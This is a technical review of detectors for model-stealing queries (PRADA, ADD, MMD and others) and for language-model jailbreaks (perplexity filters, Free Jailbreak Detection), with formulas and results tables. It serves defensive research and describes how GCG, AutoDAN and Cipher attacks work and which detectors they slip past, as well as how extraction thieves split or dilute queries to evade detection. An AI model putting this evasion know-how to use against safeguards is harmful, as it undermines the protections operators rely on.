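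The benign queries were clean CIFAR-10 images, the kind of data Schwarzer and colleagues had trained the flow on. FlowGuard's false-alarm rate is therefore high even for users whose data resembles the training data, and it is untested for legitimate users with different data.

Real network traffic could be harder still, because a new device or a software update might change legitimate traffic without any theft. The system is also meant to examine suspicious traffic, and a new type of intrusion may look unfamiliar because it is new, which is also why an operator needs to know about it. FlowGuard sits in front of the classifier and would block such traffic as a suspected theft query before the classifier could label it.

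### RADEP: adding several signals together

A defender might hope that several imperfect signals will correct one another. Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, use a weighted sum of four:

U(x) = α₁(1 − P_max) + α₂H + α₃(1 − M) + α₄σ

P_max is the confidence score, and M is the margin between the two largest probabilities. The entropy H is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The last signal, σ, estimates the model's uncertainty. One way to compute it is to run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the outputs vary.

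The first three signals, confidence, margin and entropy, are all computed from the same class probabilities. With two classes they are interchangeable. If the larger probability is p, the margin is 2p − 1 and the entropy depends only on p, so any sum of the three with positive weights ranks queries exactly as confidence does. With more classes they can disagree. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same confidence, but the first is more suspicious by margin and the second by entropy. None of the three signals reflects the overall level of the logits.

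Averaging several signals helps less when they are correlated. Suppose four signals each follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the average malicious query scores 1.5 standard deviations above the average benign one on each. Each signal alone has an AUROC of about 85.6%. Averaging the four raises it to 98.3% if they are independent within each group, but only to 86.5% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9.

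Even this small gain depends on the benign users being similar to those the defender tuned the detector on. If an unfamiliar camera makes the classifier less confident, it will probably raise the entropy and shrink the margin too. Averaging the four signals can cancel independent errors, but this error may affect all four.

RADEP detected stealing queries more accurately than Adaptive Misinformation's detector. Against Knockoff, its accuracy was 95.86% versus 86.20% on MNIST, and 88.85% versus 84.55% on CIFAR-10. The improvement may not come from the combined score, because RADEP also analyses how often queries arrive and how much they vary, and Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test the parts of the detector separately. They claim a minimal impact on legitimate queries but report accuracy and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) without a false-alarm rate or a description of the benign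 queries. They also didn't test this claim for users with different data.

### What judging queries singly gains

The best argument for SAME and FlowGuard is that they don't need to know who sent a query. They can block a thief's first query, and the operator doesn't have to log what each customer sends. Dividing an attack among many accounts can't defeat them either. When the thief in Schwarzer and colleagues' test spread 200 queries over 100 accounts, each account sent too few for PRADA to find a pattern. PRADA's detection rate fell to zero, while FlowGuard's stayed the same.

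That stability follows from FlowGuard's design, which gives an image the same score whichever account sends it. It is still an advantage wherever accounts are easy to create. Some defences that include a per-query detector lose part of this advantage. For example, Model-Guardian stops serving a user if more than half of their first 50,000 queries look malicious, although it also distorts its answers to each suspicious query before then.

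Judging each query alone also harms honest users. When the thief used one account, PRADA caught fewer attack queries than FlowGuard but flagged none of the benign ones. FlowGuard's false-alarm rate was 17%, so if errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 ordinary photographs has about a 2% chance of never being flagged. FlowGuard never considers the photographs together, so the rest can't offset a false alarm on one of them.

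## PRADA, ADD and MMD: judging a batch of queries together

A batch detector scores a group of queries, often the latest ones from a single account, so a customer's ordinary photographs can offset a strange one. It can also pick up differences that are too small to notice in one query but may be clear across a hundred. A thief needs thousands of answers to train a clone, so there are many queries to examine.

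PRADA compares an account's queries with one another, ADD compares them with the model's training data, and the MMD detector compares them with earlier traffic from honest users. The basis of comparison largely determines which legitimate customers each detector wrongly flags as model thieves.

### PRADA: do the distances look normal?

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed the detector in *PRADA* mainly to catch thieves who create synthetic queries by altering a few genuine images. Such a thief controls how much each image changes, so many of the distances between queries are nearly equal. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's queries to follow a similar pattern. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances between a client's queries no longer fit a normal distribution.

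It processes each new query in four steps:

1. The model assigns the query to a class.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the query to the nearest stored query of that class and adds this distance to a list D.
3. It stores the new query as well, unless the query is too close to one it already holds. This saves memory.
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

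The statistic is

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and d̄ is the mean. The constants aᵢ depend on the expected ordered values of a normal sample. W is close to 1 for normal data and drops when the distances bunch together.

PRADA quickly caught the JBDA attack, which alters genuine images. On an MNIST classifier, the simulated thief sent 100 genuine digits before sending altered ones, and PRADA raised the alarm after 120 queries.

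Juuti and colleagues also tested honest clients whose data differed from the training set, years before Mei and colleagues did. Some clients sent USPS digits to the MNIST classifier, some sent Belgian traffic signs to a classifier trained on German ones, and some sent images of random pixels. With δ at 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms for clients of the MNIST classifier. It never compares queries with the training data, so it doesn't flag them merely for coming from a different source. Juuti and colleagues warned that detectors that expect benign queries to resemble the training data could raise many false alarms.

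PRADA's own false alarms came from a different kind of honest client, a self-driving car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures each. Pictures were close together within a sequence but far from those in other sequences, so the distribution of distances was far from normal. With δ at 0.94, PRADA caught all four attacks on the traffic-sign classifier but often flagged the car. Lowering δ to 0.87 removed the false alarms but made PRADA miss one attack completely.

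Detectors that look for similar queries have the opposite problem from OOD scores. They flag legitimate queries for resembling one another. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested such a detector with its default settings, and most of its false alarms came from harmless camera stills.

### Why ordinary photographs get past PRADA

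A thief who sends surrogate photographs doesn't create each query from an earlier one. The photographs differ from one another much as an honest customer's do, so the distances between them look natural. Mei and colleagues found that W was slightly lower for surrogate images than for benign ones, but the gap was too small to be much use. Mixing genuine CIFAR-10 images into the thief's CIFAR-100 queries hardly changed the pattern of distances, even when the CIFAR-10 images made up 30% of the total.

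PRADA's AUROC was 41.80% on the CIFAR-10 classifier and 50.00% on the clothing classifier when the benign queries were each model's own test images. Its results were also erratic. On the MNIST classifier, AUROC was 34.84% when the honest user sent all ten USPS digits and 96.89% when the user sent only three. The number of different digits an honest user sends has no obvious connection with theft, so the high figure gives little reason to trust the method.

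### ADD: comparing a window of queries with the training data

Mei and colleagues' detector, Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD), again compares queries with the training data, but judges them as a group. It uses the features from which the classifier computes its logits. For each class c, the operator calculates the mean μ_c and covariance matrix C_c of these features across that class's training images. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The mean and covariance define a multivariate normal distribution, a simple model of the class.

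ADD keeps a sliding window of features from each account's latest N queries and groups them by predicted class. If n_c of the queries fall in class c, ADD computes their mean m_c and covariance S_c. It then measures how far this group is from the training distribution with the squared Fréchet distance:

d_c = ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr[C_c + S_c − 2(C_c S_c)^½]

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To see where the formula comes from, draw a point X from the training distribution and a point Y from the window's distribution. Their expected squared distance is

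‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr C_c + tr S_c − 2 tr Cov(X, Y)

The Fréchet distance pairs the points to make this quantity as small as possible, which means making the trace of the covariance between X and Y as large as possible. The largest possible trace is tr (C_c S_c)^½. With a single feature, the covariance is at most σs, the product of the two standard deviations, and the formula reduces to (μ − m)² + (σ − s)². ADD therefore reacts to features with the wrong mean and to those with the wrong spread.

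The malicious score for the whole window weights each class by its share of the queries:

MS = Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c

Grouping by class protects customers with narrow interests from false alarms. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and one feature, whose mean is −5 for cats and 5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Across both classes, the training images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. A customer who sends only typical cat images has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1. A comparison that ignores classes gives this customer a score of about 42, while ADD gives 0. Mei and colleagues tested the version without classes and found that it did poorly when honest users sent images from only a few classes.

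The weights limit how much a stray image can raise the score. If 15 of a customer's 16 photographs are in a class with a distance of 1 and the other is alone in a class with a distance of 30, the weighted score is 2.8, whereas adding the two distances without weights would give 31.

ADD needs no training and no examples of malicious queries. A new account's window starts out full of features from random training images, so a new customer isn't flagged because of one or two queries. Features from the customer's own queries gradually replace those from the training images.

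### How well ADD detected theft

The table compares ADD with PRADA and with the energy score, which judges one query at a time. The thief's images and the benign images from USPS and STL-10 are the same as in the earlier comparison of confidence and energy. The last four columns are percentages.

| Classifier | Benign queries | ADD window | AUROC: energy | AUROC: PRADA | AUROC: ADD | FPR95: ADD |
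|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Own test set | 8 | 99.53 | 63.04 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | USPS, 10 digits | 16 | 83.11 | 34.84 | 98.12 | 8.04 |
| MNIST | USPS, 3 digits | 16 | 82.86 | 96.89 | 97.64 | 14.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Own test set | 8 | 90.45 | 41.80 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, 9 classes | 16 | 80.21 | 91.26 | 99.76 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, 3 classes | 16 | 79.85 | 97.50 | 99.65 | 1.83 |
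| FashionMNIST | Own test set | 8 | 71.04 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Own test set | 256 | 77.19 | 85.52 | 97.93 | 11.11 |
| Flower-17 | Own test set | 32 | 87.57 | 97.50 | 99.97 | 0.00 |

ADD has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead over PRADA is less than one point when the honest user sends only three USPS digits (97.64% against 96.89%).

If FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, as the paper's numbers suggest, ADD also helps when attacks are rare. When 1% of windows are malicious, about 47% of its alarms would be correct with the nine STL classes as benign queries, and about 11% with the ten USPS digits. For the energy score, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct in either case. Most of ADD's alarms would still be wrong, but an operator could realistically investigate them.

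The full defence, D-ADD, returns a random class label when ADD flags a query. Mei and colleagues compared it with Adaptive Misinformation, the EDM ensemble and Categorical Inference Poisoning (CIP) against a thief who sent surrogate images. The figures are clone accuracy in per cent, so lower is better for the defender.

| Classifier | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | EDM | CIP | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
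| MNIST | 97.23 | 83.5 | 51.34 | 87.23 | 12.08 |
| FashionMNIST | 48.67 | 27.5 | 15.28 | 31.42 | 10.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.11 | 77.2 | 68.50 | 75.59 | 10.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.31 | 51.0 | 41.16 | 32.77 | 5.22 |
| Flower-17 | 82.35 | 27.2 | 30.15 | 12.93 | 5.88 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on the first three tasks, so those clones learned almost nothing. D-ADD did equally well against a thief who generated synthetic queries and used only the class labels. That attack produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 89.01% accuracy when the model was undefended and 10.86% when D-ADD defended it.

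The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from the detector, because D-ADD also responds more harshly than its rivals. Its random labels carry no information about the image. Adaptive Misinformation with ADD as its detector might have done nearly as well, but Mei and colleagues didn't test that combination.

Honest users appear to lose almost no accuracy under D-ADD. On each model's own test set, it left accuracy unchanged for four of the five models and lowered it by 0.09 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Mei and colleagues had chosen the alarm threshold to preserve accuracy on familiar data, with a target loss of about one part in 10,000, so a very small loss on the test set is expected.

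They don't report accuracy for customers who send USPS digits or STL-10 photographs. ADD's high AUROC shows that some threshold separates these customers from thieves fairly well, but the threshold chosen on familiar data may not be that one. If all of a digit-reading customer's windows exceeded the chosen threshold, only about one in ten answers would be right.

### How much comes from pooling alone?

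Energy saw one image at a time in these tests, while ADD saw at least eight, so some of ADD's lead must come from having more evidence. Mei and colleagues didn't test averaging the energy score over the same window, but a calculation gives a rough idea of how well that could work.

Suppose the energy scores of benign and malicious queries are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are g standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The energy score's AUROC of 80.21% with the nine STL classes corresponds to g = 1.20. Averaging n independent scores leaves the means unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n. With 16 scores, the gap grows fourfold to 4.80 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 99.97%.

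The table applies the same calculation to four of the tests. The averaged-energy column is hypothetical, and nobody has measured those values.

| Classifier and benign queries | Window | Energy, one query | Energy, averaged (calculated) | ADD (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine STL classes | 16 | 80.21% | 99.97% | 99.76% |
| MNIST, ten USPS digits | 16 | 83.11% | 99.99% | 98.12% |
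| CIFAR-100, own test set | 256 | 77.19% | Almost 100% | 97.93% |
| FashionMNIST, own test set | 8 | 71.04% | 94.2% | 100.00% |

Pooling alone could therefore explain ADD's whole advantage over energy in three of these tests. On CIFAR-100, averaged energy might have beaten ADD. The exception is the clothing classifier, where ADD's features probably contain information that the energy score lacks. Real energy scores aren't exactly normal, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. It is reasonable to assume independence in this experiment because Mei and colleagues describe filling the windows with randomly selected images.

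ADD's own formula contains a pooled score. If S_c is the average squared deviation from m_c, with n_c as the divisor, then ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr S_c equals the average squared distance of the window's class-c queries from the training mean. The malicious score can then be written as

MS = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ_c(i)‖² + Σ_c (n_c/N) · tr[C_c − 2(C_c S_c)^½]

Here hᵢ is the feature list of query i and c(i) is its predicted class. The first sum averages the queries' individual scores. Only the term containing S_c depends on how the queries vary as a group, and it disappears for a class with one query because a single query has no spread. With ten classes and a window of 16, the average class has fewer than two queries. At that size, ADD is close to an averaged per-query score that uses features instead of logits.

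### When one customer's errors are all alike

Averaging scores across a batch cancels only independent errors, as with RADEP's four signals. A customer's photographs often share a camera, scanner or lighting, so their scores may all be wrong in the same direction.

In an invented example, suspicion scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each account. The mean is 0 for customers with good cameras, 0.9 for a customer with a poor camera and 1.2 for a thief. Scores within an account share a mean but are otherwise independent. The detector flags scores above 0.6.

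| Sender | Flagged: single queries | Flagged: averages of 16 | Flagged: averages of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with a good camera | 27% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| Customer with a poor camera | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Thief | 73% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Pooling helps the first customer a great deal, but the customer with the poor camera goes from scattered false alarms to having their account flagged almost constantly. A larger window makes this worse, because more queries provide stronger evidence of a difference that is real but innocent. The overall false-alarm rate could still fall if most customers had good cameras, which would hide the harm to the others.

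Shared errors also limit how far pooling can improve detection. If any two scores from the same account had a correlation of 0.3 in the calculation for the nine STL classes, averaging 16 scores would raise AUROC from 80.21% to only 92.6%, and averaging more would still leave it below 94%.

Mei and colleagues rely on the classifier's features to avoid this problem. A good commercial model should have learned to ignore changes in background or resolution, so a photograph from an unusual camera should have features similar to those of other photographs of the same object. Their STL-10 results support this, since ADD separated those photographs from the thief's images almost perfectly, though it did somewhat worse with USPS digits. If a classifier's features changed with the camera, the error would affect every window.

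ADD's formula also seems prone to false alarms on honest users who send many pictures of the same thing. If all the images in a window are nearly identical, S_c is close to zero, so the formula subtracts almost nothing from the score, as it would for a normally varied window. Mei and colleagues suggest treating an unusually large number of similar features as a sign that a thief is padding the window with copies, but the self-driving car that photographs one road sign 30 times would also produce many similar features.

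### MMD: comparing language-model traffic with earlier traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) apply the same idea to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, looking for attempts to copy language models through their paid interfaces. They argue that a single query often reveals little, because attackers use natural questions and ordinary passages of text. Their detector therefore judges a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account or from many.

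A sentence encoder first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the window's embeddings with those of earlier benign queries by means of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m benign embeddings xᵢ and n new ones yⱼ, the squared MMD is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

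The kernel k measures the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. If not, queries tend to be more similar to others in their own group than to those in the other group, and MMD² is positive.

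Calibration requires only benign queries. Liu, Guo and Dong repeatedly draw two batches from the benign pool, compute MMD² between them and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 such values. They score a new window by averaging its MMD² against 20 benign batches. A 95th-percentile threshold should give about 5% false alarms. They found 5.3% when they compared each window with a single benign batch, but 0.3% with 20 batches. Averaging makes a new window's score vary less than the single comparisons that set the threshold, so benign windows exceed the threshold less often.

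The tests covered 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. In one, the attack queries were questions exploring medical knowledge, and the normal queries were medical questions from real chatbot users. Other attacks used text derived from Wikipedia against models for tasks such as classifying film reviews. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged, by the share of the window that came from the thief.

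| Detector | No attack queries | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, averaged | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Energy, averaged | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| PRADA, adapted to text | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

The averaged energy score comes closest to testing pooling. It differs slightly from the score Mei and colleagues used, because the text queries have no classifier logits. Liu, Guo and Dong instead sorted benign embeddings into clusters, derived substitute logits from each query's distance to each cluster, and averaged the resulting energies over the window.

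The averaged energy detected 78.6% of pure attack windows overall, flagging all of them in 11 of the 14 pairings and none in the other three. In one of those three, where the thief sent Wikipedia text to a question-answering model, it flagged 26% of benign windows and no attack windows. The thief's queries apparently scored as more familiar than the honest users' queries. Averaging 1,500 scores makes the result very consistent, so if attack queries score as more familiar than honest ones, the detector will consistently miss them.

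MMD avoids this failure because it compares whole distributions. It can detect a window with too little variety or an unusual mixture of subjects, even when the average query looks ordinary.

### Would a new legitimate customer be flagged?

The 0.3% false-alarm rate doesn't settle this question, because the simulated honest traffic came from the same source as the benign reference. Liu, Guo and Dong used 80% of each set of normal queries as the reference and took the benign test windows from the remaining 20%. Most of the image experiments did much the same by using test images to stand in for honest users.

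The detector's design suggests that a new customer could easily trigger an alarm. Suppose half of a service's past queries are about cooking and half about travel, and the kernel is 1 for two queries on the same subject and 0 otherwise. A travel agency then signs up and asks only about travel. The average similarity is 0.5 within the past queries, 1 within the agency's queries and 0.5 between the two groups, so MMD² is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Matching traffic would give a value near zero. The value is high because the mix of subjects has changed, even though the service has seen travel questions before. ADD avoids this mistake by comparing each class separately instead of all the queries at once, as MMD does.

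In one of the 14 pairings, the normal queries were questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection, and the attack queries were SQuAD-based prompts wrapped in a template. MMD flagged every window in which the attack queries made up just 5% of the total. Many legitimate applications also insert each user's question into a fixed template before sending it to a language model, so MMD could wrongly flag a developer who launches one as a thief.

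An experiment by Liu, Guo and Dong supports this. They replaced part of the benign reference with attack queries and then tested ordinary benign windows. The false-alarm rate was 1.1% with no contamination, 62.7% with 5% and 93.9% with 10%. They wanted to study what happens when a thief's queries slip into the reference, but the results also show that a small mismatch between the reference and honest traffic can cause most honest windows to be flagged. A legitimate customer whose queries differ from past traffic to a similar degree would probably be flagged too.

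The operator could add the new customer's queries to the reference, which should stop the false alarms, but the detector would then accept similar queries from anyone. When attack queries made up 10% of the reference, the detector flagged none of the windows that contained 10% attack queries, because they matched the reference. Comparing each customer's queries with their own past traffic would avoid some of these difficulties, but a new customer has none. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that legitimate traffic changes over time and recommend regularly updating the reference with trusted data and recalibrating.

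### Mixed traffic and many accounts

Batch detectors are most reliable when every query in the group has the same sender and purpose. A thief can weaken the signal by mixing in ordinary queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA would take at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself, depending on the attack and the model.

Mei and colleagues tested a thief who mixed a small number of genuine images into the surrogate queries. With 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images, the clone reached 89.27% accuracy without a defence and 25.88% against D-ADD. A clone trained only on those 5,000 images, with correct answers from the undefended model, reached 70.77%. Adding surrogate queries therefore made the clone worse when D-ADD was active. A shorter window leaves less room to hide attack queries among genuine ones, but its statistics are less reliable, so honest customers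 may face more false alarms.

Spreading an attack over many accounts is a more basic problem for PRADA and ADD. It reduced PRADA's detection rate to zero in the FlowGuard test. Juuti and colleagues accept that enough accounts can defeat PRADA, and Mei and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

The MMD detector can pool traffic from different accounts, so it can detect an attack split across them, but it needs a lot of traffic. In tests on five of the pairings, with attack queries making up 10% of each window, it flagged 93.6% of 1,500-query windows but only 4.8% of 100-query windows. A thief can also make detection harder by choosing queries that resemble benign ones. In one test, with attack queries making up 5% of the window, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, though it also lowered the clone's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

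Pooling accounts also means that a correct alarm can affect honest users. If a thief sent 150 of the 1,500 queries in a flagged window, the results count the alarm as a success, but the other 1,350 queries came from honest users, and the detector can't identify which ones. Returning random labels or false answers for the whole window would affect nine honest queries for every malicious one. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend that a person review the evidence before the operator acts against anyone, and that affected users have a clear way to appeal.

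## Free Jailbreak Detection: a language model's confidence as a warning sign

Copying a model takes thousands of answers, but a single successful jailbreak may be enough to get harmful instructions from a language model. A detector that waits for a batch of queries could catch the jailbreak too late. Researchers have tried to detect jailbreaks one at a time, from how well the model predicts the prompt's words or how confident its answer is.

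### What a language model is confident about

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its confidence is the probability of the most likely next token.

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and usually only one is right, whereas a language model can have many good choices for the next token. If a user asks for the capital of France, nearly all the probability may go to "Paris". If the user asks for a bedtime story, the model may divide the probability among "Once", "There", "In" and many others. The model's confidence is then lower for the story, even though the request is ordinary.

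The same probabilities can be used to measure how well the model predicts the prompt itself. This comes closer to measuring unfamiliarity, but a malicious prompt may not be unfamiliar. A direct request for help with a crime can be short, grammatical and made of common words, and a jailbreak that hides the request in a role-play can be just as fluent.

### Perplexity filters and clumsy prompts

Perplexity is the usual measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt x of t tokens,

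PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4), or about 5.6. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.0001, perplexity rises to about 31.6. In a 40-token prompt, the same typo would raise perplexity by only 19%, because the formula averages over more tokens.

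Perplexity filters became popular as a defence against GCG, an automated attack that adds about 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and each of the 20 added tokens has a probability of 1 in 50,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(20 × 50,000) = 1,000.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used the small language model GPT-2 to compare about 1,400 GCG prompts with roughly 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These tended to be single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, irregular symbols, misspelled English or another language.

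The best threshold for perplexity alone was almost exactly 1,000, and one typing error can push a text past it. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), doubling the last letter of a four-word comment praising a film raised its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. Changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raised it only to 237.

Alon and Kamfonas summarize their results with F2, a combination of precision and recall that favours recall, so the false-alarm rate has to be worked out from it. Their scores and the number of attacks in the test imply that perplexity alone flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts at a threshold of 400 and between 0.1% and 0.35% at 1,000. The false alarms fall mainly on short, unusual prompts, so a customer who often sends fragments of code could receive far more of them than the average.

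Adding the prompt's length as a second input nearly solved this problem in their test. GCG prompts are long because of the added string, so a classifier trained on both perplexity and length could learn that a short, strange prompt is probably harmless. F2 rose from 87.2% to 94.2%, which implies about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity resembled that of ordinary text.

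Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found more false alarms. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through by design. It caught virtually every GCG prompt, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions across five models. If 1% of prompts were GCG attacks, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

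A version that checked each stretch of ten tokens separately flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16.2% with one of the models. Short stretches are sensitive to single words. An error that makes one token a thousand times less likely doubles the perplexity of a ten-token stretch, but raises the perplexity of a 100-token prompt by only 7%. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one legitimate query in ten. They suggest using a high score to trigger further defences, such as paraphrasing the prompt, which could break up an attack string while preserving a legitimate question.

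Averages over ordinary instructions don't show how often the filter would flag people who write in a dialect or a second language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms. The filter's language model also matters. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, notes that GPT-2 learned mostly from English and gives weaker, less stable probability estimates for other languages. Specialist writing can also reverse the expected ranking. In one test on financial documents, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that malicious texts had lower perplexity than legitimate ones, with an AUROC of 19.7%.

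### How Free Jailbreak Detection works

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measure the model's confidence in the first token of its answer instead of the probability of the prompt. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), has four steps:

1. The system puts a short affirmative instruction before the user's prompt, for example one telling the model that it is a good assistant.
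2. The model reads both and computes the logits f_v for the first token of its answer, one for each token v in the vocabulary.
3. The system divides the logits by a temperature τ, applies the softmax and takes the largest probability, P = max_v exp(f_v/τ) / Σ_w exp(f_w/τ).
4. If P is below a threshold, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak. Otherwise the model continues its answer.

The model computes these logits anyway, so detection adds almost no time. In one timing test, a set of benign prompts took 394 seconds without FJD and 396 seconds with it. With a perplexity filter, the prompts took 412 seconds because the filter needed an extra pass through a model.

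Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence, even though it doesn't change which token is most likely. Chen and colleagues give an example with three tokens.

| Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 1) | 0.731 | 0.618 |
| (10, 8, 8) | 0.787 | 0.576 |

At a low temperature, confidence depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest logit, which is larger in the second row. At a high temperature, it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, which is larger in the first row. Chen and colleagues report that the logits below the top one tend to be more evenly spread for jailbreaks, as in the second row, so raising the temperature lowers the model's confidence more. They chose τ between 0 and 2 by trying values on a training set, so an operator needs some example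 jailbreaks even though FJD doesn't retrain the model.

They did not test an energy score, and the averaged energy in the MMD study didn't use a language model's own next-token logits.

### Why a jailbreak might make the model less sure

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for lower confidence. The jailbreak may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the input and disrupt its prediction. Safety training may cause the model to split probability between openings that refuse and openings that comply. Or the jailbreak may be out of distribution because it contains odd characters or obscure wording.

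The risk of false alarms depends on which explanation is right. A conflict between refusing and complying would be evidence about the request's content, and a misspelled gardening question shouldn't cause one. But if unfamiliar wording lowers confidence, that question could look like an attack. The experiments don't separate these causes.

The attention explanation has some direct support. On Vicuna-7B, the affirmative instruction had more influence on the first token after a benign prompt than after a jailbreak, so it should raise confidence more for benign prompts and widen the gap.

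An effective attack could instead raise the model's confidence. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a particular compliant phrase, and the better the search works, the more confident the model is in its first token.

### Results by model and attack

Chen and colleagues tested two families of jailbreak. Competing-objectives attacks exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. They include GCG, AutoDAN (an automated attack that produces readable text) and some handwritten prompts. Mismatched-generalization attacks put the request in a form that safety training didn't cover, such as a code. They include Cipher and other handwritten prompts.

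The table gives AUROC in per cent. The first number in each cell is for first-token confidence with temperature scaling only, and the second is for the full method with the affirmative instruction.

| Attack | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Guanaco-7B | Guanaco-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.4 / 99.9 | 95.6 / 97.3 | 3.0 / 72.5 | 52.0 / 78.3 | 96.4 / 95.2 | 63.2 / 71.2 |
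| AutoDAN | 88.7 / 95.8 | 89.0 / 92.1 | 17.1 / 79.6 | 4.7 / 93.7 | 70.8 / 89.5 | 77.1 / 74.7 |
| Handwritten, competing objectives | 92.4 / 96.4 | 82.8 / 96.5 | 43.1 / 80.5 | 55.1 / 94.9 | 56.2 / 83.1 | 62.7 / 84.4 |
| Cipher | 96.4 / 99.0 | 98.4 / 99.1 | 79.7 / 86.3 | 30.3 / 88.8 | 49.1 / 83.0 | 47.2 / 82.2 |
| Handwritten, mismatched generalization | 92.3 / 95.5 | 75.6 / 94.4 | 56.3 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 95.1 | 48.9 / 88.8 | 52.7 / 84.0 |

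Jailbreaks do not consistently make a language model less confident. Low confidence was a good warning sign on the two Llama2 models, but on the others it was often useless or misleading. With AutoDAN on Vicuna-13B, the model was more confident on the jailbreak in about 95% of pairs, as one would expect if the attack had made the model almost certain to start its answer by complying.

Most of FJD's improvement came from the affirmative instruction. On Vicuna-7B, plain first-token confidence had an AUROC of 16.2% against AutoDAN. Temperature scaling alone raised it to 17.1%, the instruction alone to 78.6%, and both together to 79.6%. FJD seems to work largely because the instruction changes the model's confidence differently for benign prompts and jailbreaks, and much less because the model is less confident on jailbreaks without it.

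Perplexity detected GCG attacks better than FJD on four of the six models, but it was close to chance against the handwritten attacks with competing objectives. Against Cipher, its AUROC was below 3% on every model. Cipher prompts follow a fixed format and include worked examples, which makes them easy to predict, so the benign prompts nearly always had higher perplexity than the attacks.

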